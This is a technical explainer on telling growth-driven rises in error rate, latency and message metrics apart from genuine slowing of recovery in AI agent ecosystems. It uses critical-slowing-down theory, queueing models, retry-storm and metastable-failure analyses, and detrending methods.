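# Separating load-driven metric changes from genuine loss of recovery in AI agent ecosystems

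## What recovery means and three ways a metric can rise

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on its own, for example by calling other software, sending messages, placing orders or running code. An agent ecosystem is many AI agents, run by different parties, that interact with each other and with shared services such as databases, message channels and rented computing power. Operators commonly watch four metrics to judge the health of such a system. The error rate is the share of requests that fail, such as 2 in every 1,000 agent requests to a booking site. The message rate is the number of messages agents exchange in a given time, such as 500 offers and counter-offers a minute on a channel where agents buy and sell. Latency is the wait for an answer, perhaps 300 milliseconds for a search service. The compute price is what an agent's owner pays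 for computing power, such as the hourly rent of a graphics processor.

Any of these four can rise simply because the ecosystem has grown. They can also rise because the system has become slower to recover from disturbances, which sometimes happens before a collapse. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration had failures within days of each other, apparently from unrelated causes. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that US users filed nearly 6 million problem reports in one week, the highest weekly total in a year, even though there had been three major outages in the past 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

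AI services pose the same problem over a longer period. Downdetector outage reports cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) show 6 days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. *Ookla* attributes the increase to rapid scale-up, cloud failures and complex agent workflows. The totals alone do not show how much of the increase is due to growth.

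### Perturbation, recovery rate and relaxation time

A perturbation is a disturbance that temporarily moves a system away from its normal state, such as a faulty update, a burst of requests or a dead server. The deviation is the gap between a metric's current value and its normal value. The recovery rate, λ (lambda), is the fractional rate at which the deviation shrinks, and the relaxation time is 1/λ. If λ is constant, a deviation of initial size x₀ shrinks to x₀·exp(−λt) after time t. About 37% of it remains after one relaxation time, since exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

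Suppose an error rate normally sits at 0.2% and an incident pushes it to 2.2%, a deviation of 2 percentage points. With a recovery rate of 1 per minute, 0.74 points of that deviation remain after one minute, 0.27 after two and 0.10 after three. At half that recovery rate, the figures are 1.21, 0.74 and 0.45.

A disturbance to a system with many interacting parts breaks up into several patterns that fade at different speeds, and the slowest determines how long the whole system takes to settle. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) therefore takes the relaxation time to be 1/|λ₁|, where λ₁ is the decay rate of the slowest pattern (the "dominant eigenvalue", which is negative for a stable system). The paper also cites the ecologist C. S. Holling's distinction between how fast a system returns after a disturbance and how large a disturbance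 it can absorb. The recovery rate measures the speed of return, and whether it also indicates how large a disturbance the system can absorb depends on the system.

Recovery should be timed from when the cause of the disruption is gone. During an outage on 18 November 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) saw its count of server errors, normally very low, jump, fall back for a while and jump again. A database query was regenerating a configuration file every five minutes, sometimes incorrectly, and each bad file was a new perturbation. Treating the whole episode as one slow recovery would have made the recovery rate look far too low.

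### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down is the lengthening of the relaxation time as a system nears a point where its normal state stops being stable. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, give a small example in which one can follow every step:

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is its rate of change, c is a positive constant, a is the normal state, and b, which is larger than a, is a point of no return. If a disturbance lifts x a little above a, the right-hand side is negative and x falls back toward a. If it lifts x past b, the right-hand side is positive and x keeps rising. Close to the normal state, the recovery rate is c(b − a).

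If c = 0.5 and b lies 2 units above a, the recovery rate is 1 per minute and the relaxation time is one minute. When the gap narrows to 0.2 units, the rate falls to 0.1 per minute and the relaxation time rises to ten minutes. When the gap closes, the system no longer recovers. Because the recovery rate shrinks with the gap in this model, the response to a small, harmless disturbance can indicate what a large one would do. Scheffer and colleagues add that in more realistic models the two are not strictly proportional but still move in the same direction, and that the slowing typically begins far from the threshold.

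A slow return also lets successive shocks pile up. If a shock of size 1 arrives every minute, always upward, and the recovery rate is 1 per minute, 37% of each shock remains when the next arrives, and the deviation just after a shock settles at about 1.6. With the same shocks, it settles at 2.5 when the rate is 0.5 and at 10.5 when the rate is 0.1. Real shocks go both up and down and partly cancel, so slower recovery widens the swings around the average without moving the average. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it, because more of the earlier deviation remains. When Scheffer and colleagues raised the harvest in a simulated fish or game population, pushing it closer to collapse, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90.

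Field evidence is mixed. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* found in aerial images of European marshes that plants consistently took longer to recover where flooding stress was higher, and transplanting experiments in Europe and North America gave the same result. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found that models of a honey bee colony slow down before collapse. Temperature records from real hives also showed the expected trends, but these barely distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in mean temperature distinguished them slightly better. The marsh study measured recovery directly and the bee study inferred it from fluctuations, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

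A system with a normal relaxation time can still collapse, because collapse can occur without any slowing beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list several ways this can happen: one overwhelming shock, an unlucky run of large fluctuations, or conditions that change faster than the system can follow.

### Why variance alone cannot settle the question

The simplest model of a metric that shocks keep disturbing and that keeps recovering is

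dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The symbol x now stands for the deviation from normal, and dx for its change during a very short time dt. The recovery term, −λx dt, pulls x back toward zero at the recovery rate λ, more strongly the farther x is from zero. The term σ dW represents the shocks. dW is a random number with variance dt, as likely to be positive as negative, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. This model is called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

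The variance, which is the average squared deviation, settles at σ²/(2λ), where shocks and recovery balance. A deviation that shrinks at rate λ has a square that shrinks at rate 2λ, so recovery removes variance at 2λ times its current value, while shocks add σ² per unit of time. The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and itself one time step earlier, is exp(−λΔt) for a step of length Δt, whatever the size of the shocks. A deviation shrinks by that factor over the step, and the new shocks are independent of the old value.

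*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) applies the same two formulas to sea temperatures. It calls the recovery rate α and uses λ for something else, which can confuse readers who move between papers.

Now put numbers in, with one reading per minute:

| Situation | λ (per minute) | σ² | Relaxation time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
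|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 1 minute | 1 | 0.37 |
| Bigger shocks | 1 | 4 | 1 minute | 2 | 0.37 |
| Slower recovery | 0.5 | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 | 0.61 |
| Slower recovery, smaller shocks | 0.5 | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 | 0.61 |

Doubling σ² and halving λ have the same effect on the variance, and only the autocorrelation distinguishes them. Growth alone can produce the row with bigger shocks, because doubling the number of agents that fail independently doubles σ² for the total failure count. The last row is worse for an operator because recovery takes twice as long, but smaller shocks keep the variance unchanged.

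Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn of the same false alarm in ecology, where a more variable climate increases a population's variance even though the population has not become less resilient. They advise also estimating the return rate itself, for instance from small deliberate disturbances.

The readings must also be frequent enough to distinguish the middle two rows. With one reading an hour, the autocorrelation is practically zero whether λ is 1 or 0.5 per minute.

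Autocorrelation also has weaknesses. The model assumes that each shock ends at once, but many last longer. If a supplier's service goes down for ten minutes, the agents that depend on it see errors for ten minutes, however fast they could recover. If such long disturbances become more common, successive readings will resemble each other more even though λ has not changed. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) makes the general point that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a purely linear system because lasting, correlated noise has changed over time. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that both can also rise, with no tipping point near, in systems whose parts affect one another unequally, so that a disturbance in one part grows in another before it fades.

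The opposite error, missing a real loss of recovery, is also possible. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) examines a measurement that mixes a part losing its stability with a part that stays steady. Suppose the weakening part contributes 1 unit of variance to an error rate and steady background failures contribute 9, both with λ = 1. If the weakening part's recovery rate halves, the total variance rises from 10 to 11 and the one-minute autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.41. Few operators would notice either change. The signal emerges only close to the threshold, when little time is left to act.

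### Load-driven change, load-driven slowing and structural loss of recovery

Load is the work arriving per unit of time, capacity is the most work the system can complete per unit of time, and headroom is capacity minus load. These definitions distinguish three ways a metric can rise.

In a *load-driven change*, a metric moves with load while the relaxation time stays the same. Suppose the number of agents doubles, the operator doubles the servers, and failed requests go from 40 a minute to 80. The service still recovers from losing a server in one minute. Nothing is wrong, so an alarm set at 60 failures a minute needs a new threshold.

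In *load-driven slowing*, recovery takes longer because load has used up headroom, and it speeds up again when load falls or the operator adds capacity. A backlog clears only with the capacity left over from handling new work.

A *structural loss of recovery* means that a system recovers more slowly than before at the same load and capacity because its parts respond to one another differently. For example, there may be a new rule for retrying failed requests, or the agents may all have come to rely on the same signal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), large populations of language-model agents recommended unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see running totals of earlier recommendations, runaway cascades followed, and these corrected themselves less than cascades among humans do. The experiment measured popularity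 rather than how quickly the system recovered, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a system's ability to correct itself can depend on which agents are in it and what they can see, independently of load.

A comparison at equal load and equal capacity separates the last two cases, but it will miss faults that appear only under stress. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) on its outage of 12 November describes servers that simultaneously faced reduced capacity during planned maintenance, extra traffic from its Teams service and the North American peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits, but a latent defect in Windows made the servers unresponsive. Measurements of recovery on quiet days would probably not have revealed the defect.

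More capacity cures load-driven slowing, but a system can lose its ability to recover before that capacity arrives. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates one server that can complete 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients resend a request after 9 seconds without an answer, up to three times. The arrival rate jumps to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then drops back to 9.5. The queue is still full 600 seconds later.

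First-attempt load, which excludes retries, has returned to its old level, but total load has not. If every request goes out four times, 9.5 requests a second become 38, nearly four times what the server can handle. This extra load is called retry amplification, and the server is stuck in a metastable failure, a degraded state that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) similarly describes self-sustaining bad behaviour after a finite shock.

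Without retries, the same model has no stuck state. At 9.5 requests a second, even a full queue drains in a time proportional to its length. With retries, Alvaro and colleagues find that the expected recovery time climbs sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. The server recovers when arrivals are cut to 8 a second, well below the rate it was handling before the spike. The same retry rule does little harm at 8 requests a second but can keep the server stuck at 9.5, because the server has less spare capacity.

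## How load changes latency, error rates and recovery time

To judge whether a rise in latency or errors is a bad sign, an operator needs to know how much of it load alone would cause. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an exact answer for a few simple systems. It also shows that a healthy service can recover far more slowly when it is busy than when it is quiet.

### One server with random arrivals

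The M/M/1 queue models a single server, such as a search service that handles agents' queries one at a time. Queries arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per second, and the server handles them in order, finishing an average of μ (mu) per second when it has work to do. Each M stands for "memoryless", which means that the time since the last arrival doesn't affect when the next one comes, and the time already spent on a query doesn't affect how much longer it will take. The 1 is the number of servers.

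The mean latency W follows from two facts. An arriving request waits for everything ahead of it and then for its own service, so if L requests are present on average, W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number present also equals the arrival rate times the average stay, so L = aW. Combining the two gives

W = 1/(μ − a)

which is one divided by the headroom.

For recovery, Gamarnik and Goldberg (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence to Stationarity of the M/M/N Queue*, cite an exact result: the recovery rate is (√μ − √a)², so the relaxation time is 1/(√μ − √a)². The square roots come from a question about busy spells. Once the queue has emptied, nothing of an earlier disturbance remains. Suppose n requests are present at the start. For the server to stay busy without a break for t seconds, the number of arrivals must come within n of the number of requests it could have finished in that time. A standard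 bound on random counts puts the probability of this at no more than

rⁿ · exp[(ar + μ/r − a − μ)t]

for any r of 1 or more. The bound is tightest at r = √(μ/a), where the exponent becomes −(√μ − √a)²t. A longer initial queue raises the starting value but leaves the rate of decline alone.

With μ = 10 per second, the formulas give the values below. The last column assumes that clients give up after 9 seconds and do not retry.

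| Arrivals per second | Utilisation | Mean latency | Relaxation time | Requests taking over 9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | practically none |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 s | 9 s | practically none |
| 9 | 90% | 1 s | 38 s | 0.012% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 s | 156 s | 1.1% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 s | 66 min | 41% |

Nothing breaks in this table, yet raising arrivals from 5 to 9.5 a second makes latency 10 times longer and the relaxation time about 134 times longer. Near capacity the relaxation time is roughly 4μ/(μ − a)², so halving the headroom (μ − a) doubles the latency and quadruples the recovery time. *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* (1955) gives the same scaling, with the relaxation time growing as 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ (rho) is utilisation, and the mean queue only as 1/(1 − ρ). It describes the slower recovery as often more detrimental than the longer queue.

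The relaxation time describes the slowest-fading part of a disturbance. Other parts fade sooner, so the measured recovery time in a real incident at 95% utilisation may well be less than 156 seconds. The model assumes that requests arrive independently. When agents all wake on the hour or all react to the same price change, their requests arrive in bunches, so waits are longer than the formula predicts at the same average load.

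### Services that add servers

At the other extreme, a service may start a new server for every request, so no request waits. This is the M/M/∞ queue. If each job takes 2 seconds on average, μ is 0.5 per second for each server. At 100 arrivals a second, the number of jobs in progress has a mean and variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14. At 400 arrivals a second, the mean and variance are both 800, and the standard deviation is about 28.

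Recovery time does not change. If 50 extra jobs start at once, each finishes independently of the others, and about 37% of them remain after 2 seconds at either load. The relaxation time is 1/μ. In terms of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process from the previous section, growth has raised σ², the size of the shocks, from 200 to 800 and left λ at 0.5. The variance of work in progress has quadrupled because of load alone.

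Most services have a fixed pool of servers, at least over the minutes that matter in an incident. Gamarnik and Goldberg show that such a pool acts like an M/M/1 queue when every server is busy and like an M/M/∞ queue when at least one is idle, and that it cannot recover faster than either would alone. For a large pool of n servers, the behaviour changes from one kind to the other at a utilisation of about 1 − 1.86/√n.

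In a pool of 100 servers that each complete one job a second, the relaxation time stays close to one second, the length of a single job, until utilisation reaches about 81%. Above that, the M/M/1 formula applies to the pool as a whole and gives 3.8 seconds at 90% and 15.6 seconds at 95%. With 10,000 servers, the threshold is about 98%. The recovery time of a very large service can therefore look independent of load for years, then climb steeply once utilisation passes 98%.

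### What load does to an error rate

A service's measured error rate fluctuates less as its traffic grows. Suppose each request fails with probability 0.2%, independently of the others. At 1,000 requests a minute, the average is two failures a minute, but about one minute in 19 has five or more, an error rate of at least 0.5%. At 100,000 requests a minute, the average is 200 failures with a standard deviation of 14, so the measured rate rarely falls outside 0.17% to 0.23%. An alarm set at 0.5% would go off several times an hour at the lower traffic level and almost never at the higher one.

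Higher request volume can raise the lag-1 autocorrelation of the measured error rate, which is used as a sign of slow recovery, even when recovery has not slowed. Sampling noise is unrelated from one minute to the next, so it lowers the correlation between successive readings, and this effect shrinks as volume grows. Suppose the true failure probability varies around 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and a one-minute autocorrelation of 0.37. The measured error rate then has an autocorrelation of about 0.04 at 1,000 requests a minute and 0.34 at 100,000. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, and the rise comes entirely from having more data.

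Near capacity, higher load raises the error rate by causing more timeouts. In an M/M/1 queue with service rate μ and arrival rate a, the probability that a request takes longer than T seconds is exp(−(μ − a)T). With a 9-second timeout, going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals a second raises load by less than 6% but makes a timeout about 90 times as likely. The error rate of a healthy service will therefore rise sharply near capacity, so a sharp rise alone is not evidence that anything inside the service has changed.

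### The retry storm, step by step

So far we have assumed that clients give up after a timeout. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, they retry up to three times, and the load formulas no longer hold.

Before the spike, with 9.5 arrivals a second against a capacity of 10, about 19 requests are in the system on average and a little over 1% of requests exceed the 9-second timeout. At 200 seconds the arrival rate jumps to 20. The queue gains about 10 requests a second and reaches 100 in roughly 8 seconds. A request that joins the queue at that point waits about 10 seconds, which exceeds the timeout, so its client sends it again. The original stays in the queue, and the server eventually processes it even though the client has stopped waiting.

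The spike ends at 400 seconds. With the usual headroom of 0.5 a second, a plain queue would shrink from 100 back to 19 in about 160 seconds on average, but the simulated queue is still full after 600 seconds.

To explain this, Alvaro and colleagues describe the system with two numbers. The first, u, counts the requests at the server, waiting or in service. The second, v, counts the requests in what queueing theorists call the orbit, which are those that have timed out, or will time out according to the model, and that clients will send again. The model assigns a rate to every possible step, such as a new arrival, a completed request, a retry or a client giving up.

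Whether a new request ends up in the orbit depends on the length of the queue it joins. The server completes 90 requests in 9 seconds on average, so a request with 40 ahead of it is nearly certain to finish in time. The model's formula gives a timeout probability of roughly 0.4% with 65 requests at the server, 6% with 75, 53% with 90 and 87% with 100.

When v requests are in the orbit, they leave at a rate of v/9 a second, and three in four of those departures are retries. Retries therefore add v/12 requests a second, making the total arrival rate 9.5 + v/12. Six requests in the orbit are enough to bring that to 10 and use up the headroom. The orbit settles at six when about 6.7% of requests time out, which happens with about 75 requests at the server. The queue tends to shrink when fewer requests than this are at the server, but with more it grows, causing more timeouts and a larger orbit.

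This rough calculation agrees with the paper's direct computation of recovery times, which rise sharply near 75. For each state, the expected time to recover equals the average stay in that state plus the expected recovery times of the neighbouring states, weighted by the chance of moving to each. Solving these equations together gives the time for a full queue to return to its average size. The paper's map of the most likely movements is less precise. The paper puts the map's turning point at about 65 requests in one place and about 100 in another.

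A queue without retries cannot get stuck this way because its arrival rate does not depend on its length. Whether 5 or 500 requests are waiting, it shrinks by an average of μ − a requests per second. Retries make the arrival rate depend on the queue's length, so the queue can stay short or stay full at the same first-attempt load.

The same arithmetic explains why throttling works. In their recovery experiments, Alvaro and colleagues cap the orbit (the pool of requests waiting to be retried) at 20, so retries can add at most about 1.7 requests a second. With 9.5 fresh requests a second, the total is 11.2, which is above capacity, and the queue stays full. Cutting fresh requests to 8 a second lowers the total to 9.7, and the queue drains. A larger orbit would require a deeper cut.

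High load also makes the server more likely to get stuck. At 9.5 requests a second, even a plain queue holds 75 or more requests about 2% of the time by chance, so the server could get stuck without a spike. At 8 requests a second, the fraction is about one in 20 million.

### Reading recovery times from eigenvalues

The equations for recovery time become numerically unstable near the trap, so Alvaro and colleagues also use a second method. They put all the rates into a large matrix, which determines how the probabilities of the different states change over time, and compute its eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to the long-run average, which does not decay. The eigenvalue next closest to zero corresponds to the slowest-fading pattern and so sets the relaxation time, as in the previous section. Getting within 1% of the long-run average takes at least 3.9 relaxation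 times.

If the system has two states in which it can linger, such as an almost empty queue and a full one, this second eigenvalue is close to zero, and its inverse is approximately the average time the system takes to escape from the less persistent state. In the model, the eigenvalue is close to zero at 9.5 arrivals a second and clearly further from zero at 8. The full queue does eventually drain in this model, but that can take a very long time. Changing any one setting far enough removes the second state. With the other settings fixed, both states exist only at arrival rates between about 9 and 10.5 a second. Below that range the queue always recovers, and above it the queue is simply overloaded.

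All these figures come from a simplified model. The authors had to adjust the arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43 and the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds to match their more detailed simulation, and the predictions drifted noticeably without these adjustments. The figure of 75 is better read as a range of 65 to 100.

A real outage followed much the same course in October 2025, when a fault in Amazon's cloud cut off DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), engineers had repaired the fault by 2:25 in the morning, but the system that manages the physical machines behind rented servers did not recover. It had to renew a lease, a kind of regular check-in, with each machine. There were so many machines that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.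 The system made no progress until 4:14, when engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting parts of it. By 5:28 it had renewed every lease.

Such cases also occur outside Amazon. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, according to Borrill's *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Padhi (2026) argues in *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* that autonomous agents increase the risk, because each can respond to a fault exactly as designed while all of them retry at once.

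### Parts that recover alone but not together

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* looks for the flaw that makes metastable failures possible. In its retry example, a server can process 35 requests per time step, the load is 30, and clients resend any unanswered request every 4 steps. After a mild surge, the system recovers and briefly completes more work than usual. After a longer or stronger surge, the backlog of unanswered requests grows without limit, even though the load has returned to 30.

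The server and the clients can each recover on their own. The server clears its queue as long as it receives fewer than 35 items per step, and the clients' lists of unanswered requests shrink as long as answers to those requests arrive faster than new requests. When they interact, each one's recovery process hinders the other's. Clients retry unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server processes its queue in order of arrival, so it spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered, and the clients' lists don't get shorter.

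The paper calls this kind of cycle a metastable fault. In such a loop, each component would settle down alone, but every component can push the next one away from its normal state. The paper proves that, within its definitions, a metastable failure requires such a fault, but the order in which the system does its work determines whether a fault leads to a failure. With the same load of 30 and capacity of 35, the system recovers despite the loop if the server handles first attempts before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt.

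The break-even point is the same as in the other model. In the paper's example, the headroom is 5 requests per step and retries are 4 steps apart, so the break-even point is 5 times 4, or 20 unanswered requests. Resending 20 requests every 4 steps adds 5 per step, which uses all the headroom. Headroom determines how large a shock the system can survive, but whether there is a trap at all depends on the rules for retries and for the order of work.

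This is why the paper objects to earlier work, which mostly equates metastability with self-sustaining overload. It argues that this description names the symptom, leads operators to shed load when they should change the order of work, and misses failures that look different. In its main example, from a large gaming platform, a manager program kept a minimum number of servers awake and expected regular heartbeat signals from each. Overloaded servers sent theirs late, so the manager put them to sleep and woke others. Sleep took effect at once but waking took longer, so for a while fewer servers carried the load, and they fell behind too. The number of active servers kept swinging even after the servers that had originally crashed were available again. The paper proposes delaying each sleep command by more than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout, which needs no extra capacity.

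The example supports the objection only in part, since overloaded servers keep the cycle going. A later stage of the Amazon outage supports it better. New machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed on healthy machines, removed them from service, and restored them when the next check succeeded. AWS reports that these repeated changes then overloaded the checking system, which removed more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning off automatic removal. An operator watching only queue lengths and request rates would have found little to explain how the problem began.

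### Recovery time plotted against utilisation

Operators can use these results to test whether load explains a slower recovery, by plotting each incident's recovery time against the service's utilisation at that time. Suppose the single server from the table recovered in 9 seconds at 80% utilisation in January and in 38 seconds at 90% in June. Both points lie on the curve given by the M/M/1 formula, so the slowing is load-driven. If the server takes 38 seconds at 80% in September, the curve itself has moved, which load cannot explain. The operator should then look for a structural loss of recovery in whatever has changed since January, such as a retry rule, a timeout or the mix of agents.

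Utilisation here has to mean first-attempt load divided by capacity. If retries count as load, a server stuck in a retry storm shows a utilisation of 100% or more, and its slow recovery looks like the ordinary effect of being busy. (A later section deals with the choice of denominator in general.)

At a given utilisation, the M/M/1 relaxation time is inversely proportional to capacity. At 95% utilisation, a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second should recover in 15.6 seconds, and one with a capacity of 10 should take 156. If a service's capacity has grown tenfold and it still takes 156 seconds to recover at 95%, it is taking ten times as long as the model predicts, but a plot of recovery time against utilisation will not show the problem. The simplest safeguard is to compare incidents at equal capacity. Multiplying each recovery time by capacity before plotting also works, except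 for large pools with idle servers, where the relaxation time depends on the length of a job.

The plot is hard to interpret at high utilisation. On the server with a capacity of 10, the expected relaxation time is 108 seconds at 94% utilisation, 156 at 95% and 245 at 96%, so an error of one percentage point in measured utilisation can look like a large shift. At 50%, the same error changes the expected time by about 5%. Incidents at moderate load are therefore better evidence.

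A service can fail to recover from a surge even if its normal load is moderate. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. Arrivals rise to 15 a second for ten minutes and then return to 5. If the queue can hold 35 requests, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, almost nobody times out, and the service recovers. If it can hold 150, the wait reaches 15 seconds, and latency is still high when the simulation ends half an hour later. Without retries, a queue of 150 would have drained in about 30 seconds. The two runs differ only in queue size, which at 50% utilisation changes the recovery time from seconds to more than half an hour. When the researchers tested the larger queue on Amazon's infrastructure, with a stand-in service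 that only waits, it also failed to recover.

Alvaro and colleagues model a more extreme case with two servers in a chain. The first receives 0.5 requests per second and the second can complete 2.8, so utilisation is only 18%. A plain queue with those rates would have a relaxation time of about one second. With 5-second timeouts and retries, the model takes about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle to its long-run behaviour.

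The size of a disturbance affects recovery as much as its timing does. If a short interruption lengthens the queue of the server with 9.5 arrivals a second from the usual 19 requests to 40, the server recovers as though clients never retried, because almost no request with 40 others ahead of it takes 9 seconds. Its point on the plot then lies on the curve. If the queue reaches 100, the same server can stay stuck indefinitely. Points on the plot are therefore comparable only for disturbances of similar size, and a long record of small incidents that all fall on the curve does not show that a large one will too.

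## Removing growth and daily cycles from a metric

Variance and autocorrelation measure recovery only if a metric fluctuates around a steady level, and metrics in a growing agent ecosystem rarely do. Traffic grows from month to month, rises every morning and falls every night, and error counts, message counts and latency move with it. Readings at 10:00 and 10:01 are similar partly because both come from a busy morning, and that similarity raises autocorrelation, which looks like slow recovery.

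Suppose a metric has one reading a minute and consists of pure noise with variance 1. Successive readings are unrelated, so the true lag-1 autocorrelation is zero. Now add a daily cycle that swings one unit above and below the average. The cycle has a variance of 0.5 and adds nearly the same amount to successive readings, so the autocorrelation becomes 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.33, which would imply a relaxation time of 0.9 minutes. If growth doubles the swing, the cycle's variance rises to 2, the autocorrelation to 0.67 and the implied relaxation time to 2.5 minutes, even though recovery has not changed. A steady climb also raises the autocorrelation. If the metric rises by 3 units over the period, the climb adds a variance of 0.75 to the noise and gives an autocorrelation of 0.43.

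Detrending means estimating a metric's normal level at each moment and subtracting it, which leaves the residuals. If the estimate follows the data too loosely, some of the growth or daily cycle stays in the residuals and looks like slow recovery. If it follows the data too closely, it absorbs the slow returns to normal that the analysis is meant to measure.

### Moving averages

The simplest method subtracts a centered moving average from the metric. It assumes that, within the averaging window, the normal level stays nearly constant or changes linearly and the fluctuations average out. The window must therefore be much shorter than the cycle and much longer than the relaxation time.

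The table applies this to the first section's example, in which the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per minute and the true variance rises from 1 to 2. It assumes frequent readings and a window centred on each reading.

| Window | Variance left at λ = 1 | Variance left at λ = 0.5 | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.97 | 1.86 | 93% |
| 20 minutes | 0.90 | 1.57 | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 0.78 | 1.17 | 50% |
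| 5 minutes | 0.59 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 2 minutes | 0.30 | 0.32 | 7% |

When the window is much shorter than the relaxation time, the variance left over is close to σ²w/12, where w is the window's length. This formula doesn't include the recovery rate λ, so for a given window length, the result reflects only the size of the shocks.

A reasonable minimum window is 20 times the longest relaxation time the operator wants to detect. A window based on today's relaxation time would be too short once recovery slows. An operator who wants to detect a relaxation time of 10 minutes should use a window of about 200 minutes.

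Many analysts instead set the smoothing as a share of the record's length. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) used 10% on simulated data that had a slow trend and no cycle. On four weeks of data from an online service, 10% is 2.8 days, which would remove almost none of the daily cycle.

### Why live monitoring may use only past data

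A centred window includes readings from after the moment in question. Suppose an error rate jumps by 10 percentage points at noon and stays there. With a 60-minute centred window, the average for 11:50 includes 20 minutes of readings from after the jump, so it is 3.3 points too high. The residual at 11:50 therefore shifts before the error rate has changed. A test on historical data that uses this window can appear to give an early warning that no operator could have received at the time.

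A trailing window, which ends at the current reading, avoids the problem. For this reason, *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) uses only past data in its analysis of COVID-19 cases. Similarly, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) uses a trailing average to remove the trend from drone rotor speeds before calculating the autocorrelation over a second sliding window.

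Because a trailing average lags behind the metric, a 200-minute trailing window leaves about 43% of the height of a daily cycle in the residuals, compared with about 3% for a centred window of the same length. An operator working live therefore needs to remove the daily cycle with another method first and use the trailing average only for what remains.

The second window, over which the variance or autocorrelation is calculated, must also be long enough to contain several slow recoveries. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) bases this window's length on the slowest decay rates of the uncontrolled system, which gives 15.7 seconds, and detrends with a half-second window. Autocorrelation values obtained with such a short detrending window are comparable only between runs processed in the same way.

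### Gaussian smoothing

A plain moving average weights every reading in the window equally, so it jumps when a large spike enters the window and again when the spike leaves. A Gaussian smoother weights readings by a bell curve, so nearby readings count more than distant ones. Its bandwidth is the standard deviation of that curve. A bandwidth of about 17 minutes corresponds to a 60-minute moving average, because the two sets of weights have about the same standard deviation. The assumptions are the same as for a moving average, and live use requires the half of the curve that covers past readings.

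The choice between these two methods matters much less than the bandwidth. In Luxembourg's COVID-19 data, Proverbio and colleagues matched both to the seven-day reporting cycle, and the two sets of residuals had a correlation of 0.95. Residuals from an ARIMA model, which predicts each reading from earlier ones, had a correlation of only 0.23 with the Gaussian ones. ARIMA is a poor choice for measuring recovery because, if the model fits well, its predictions already include the gradual return to normal and the residuals contain only the new shocks.

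### The same hour last week

Subtracting the value recorded at the same time a week earlier removes both daily and weekly cycles. This method uses only past data, but it assumes that the cycles repeat exactly. It needs no smoothing bandwidth, because a week is far longer than most relaxation times. Steady growth adds only a constant to the differences.

Subtracting last week's value from this week's doubles the variance, because each residual combines the fluctuations of two weeks. The autocorrelation stays the same as long as recovery does. If the recovery rate halves from 1 to 0.5 per minute, the one-minute autocorrelation should rise from 0.37 to 0.61, but for the first week it reaches only 0.53 because each residual still includes a value from before the change. An outage last Tuesday also reappears this Tuesday as a dip of the same size. Operators should exclude known incidents or subtract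 the median of several previous weeks.

Differencing can make warning statistics worse predictors when the cycle is weak. Miller, O'Dea and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, simulated a disease whose transmission varied with the seasons and slowly increased towards the point at which an epidemic could sustain itself. They calculated warning statistics on the raw weekly cases, on the difference from the same week a year earlier, and on the cases after a standard procedure had separated out the season. Removing the season either made autocorrelation a worse predictor or barely changed its performance. Many of the simulated series had sporadic small outbreaks and no visible season, so subtracting the previous year's outbreaks added artificial patterns.

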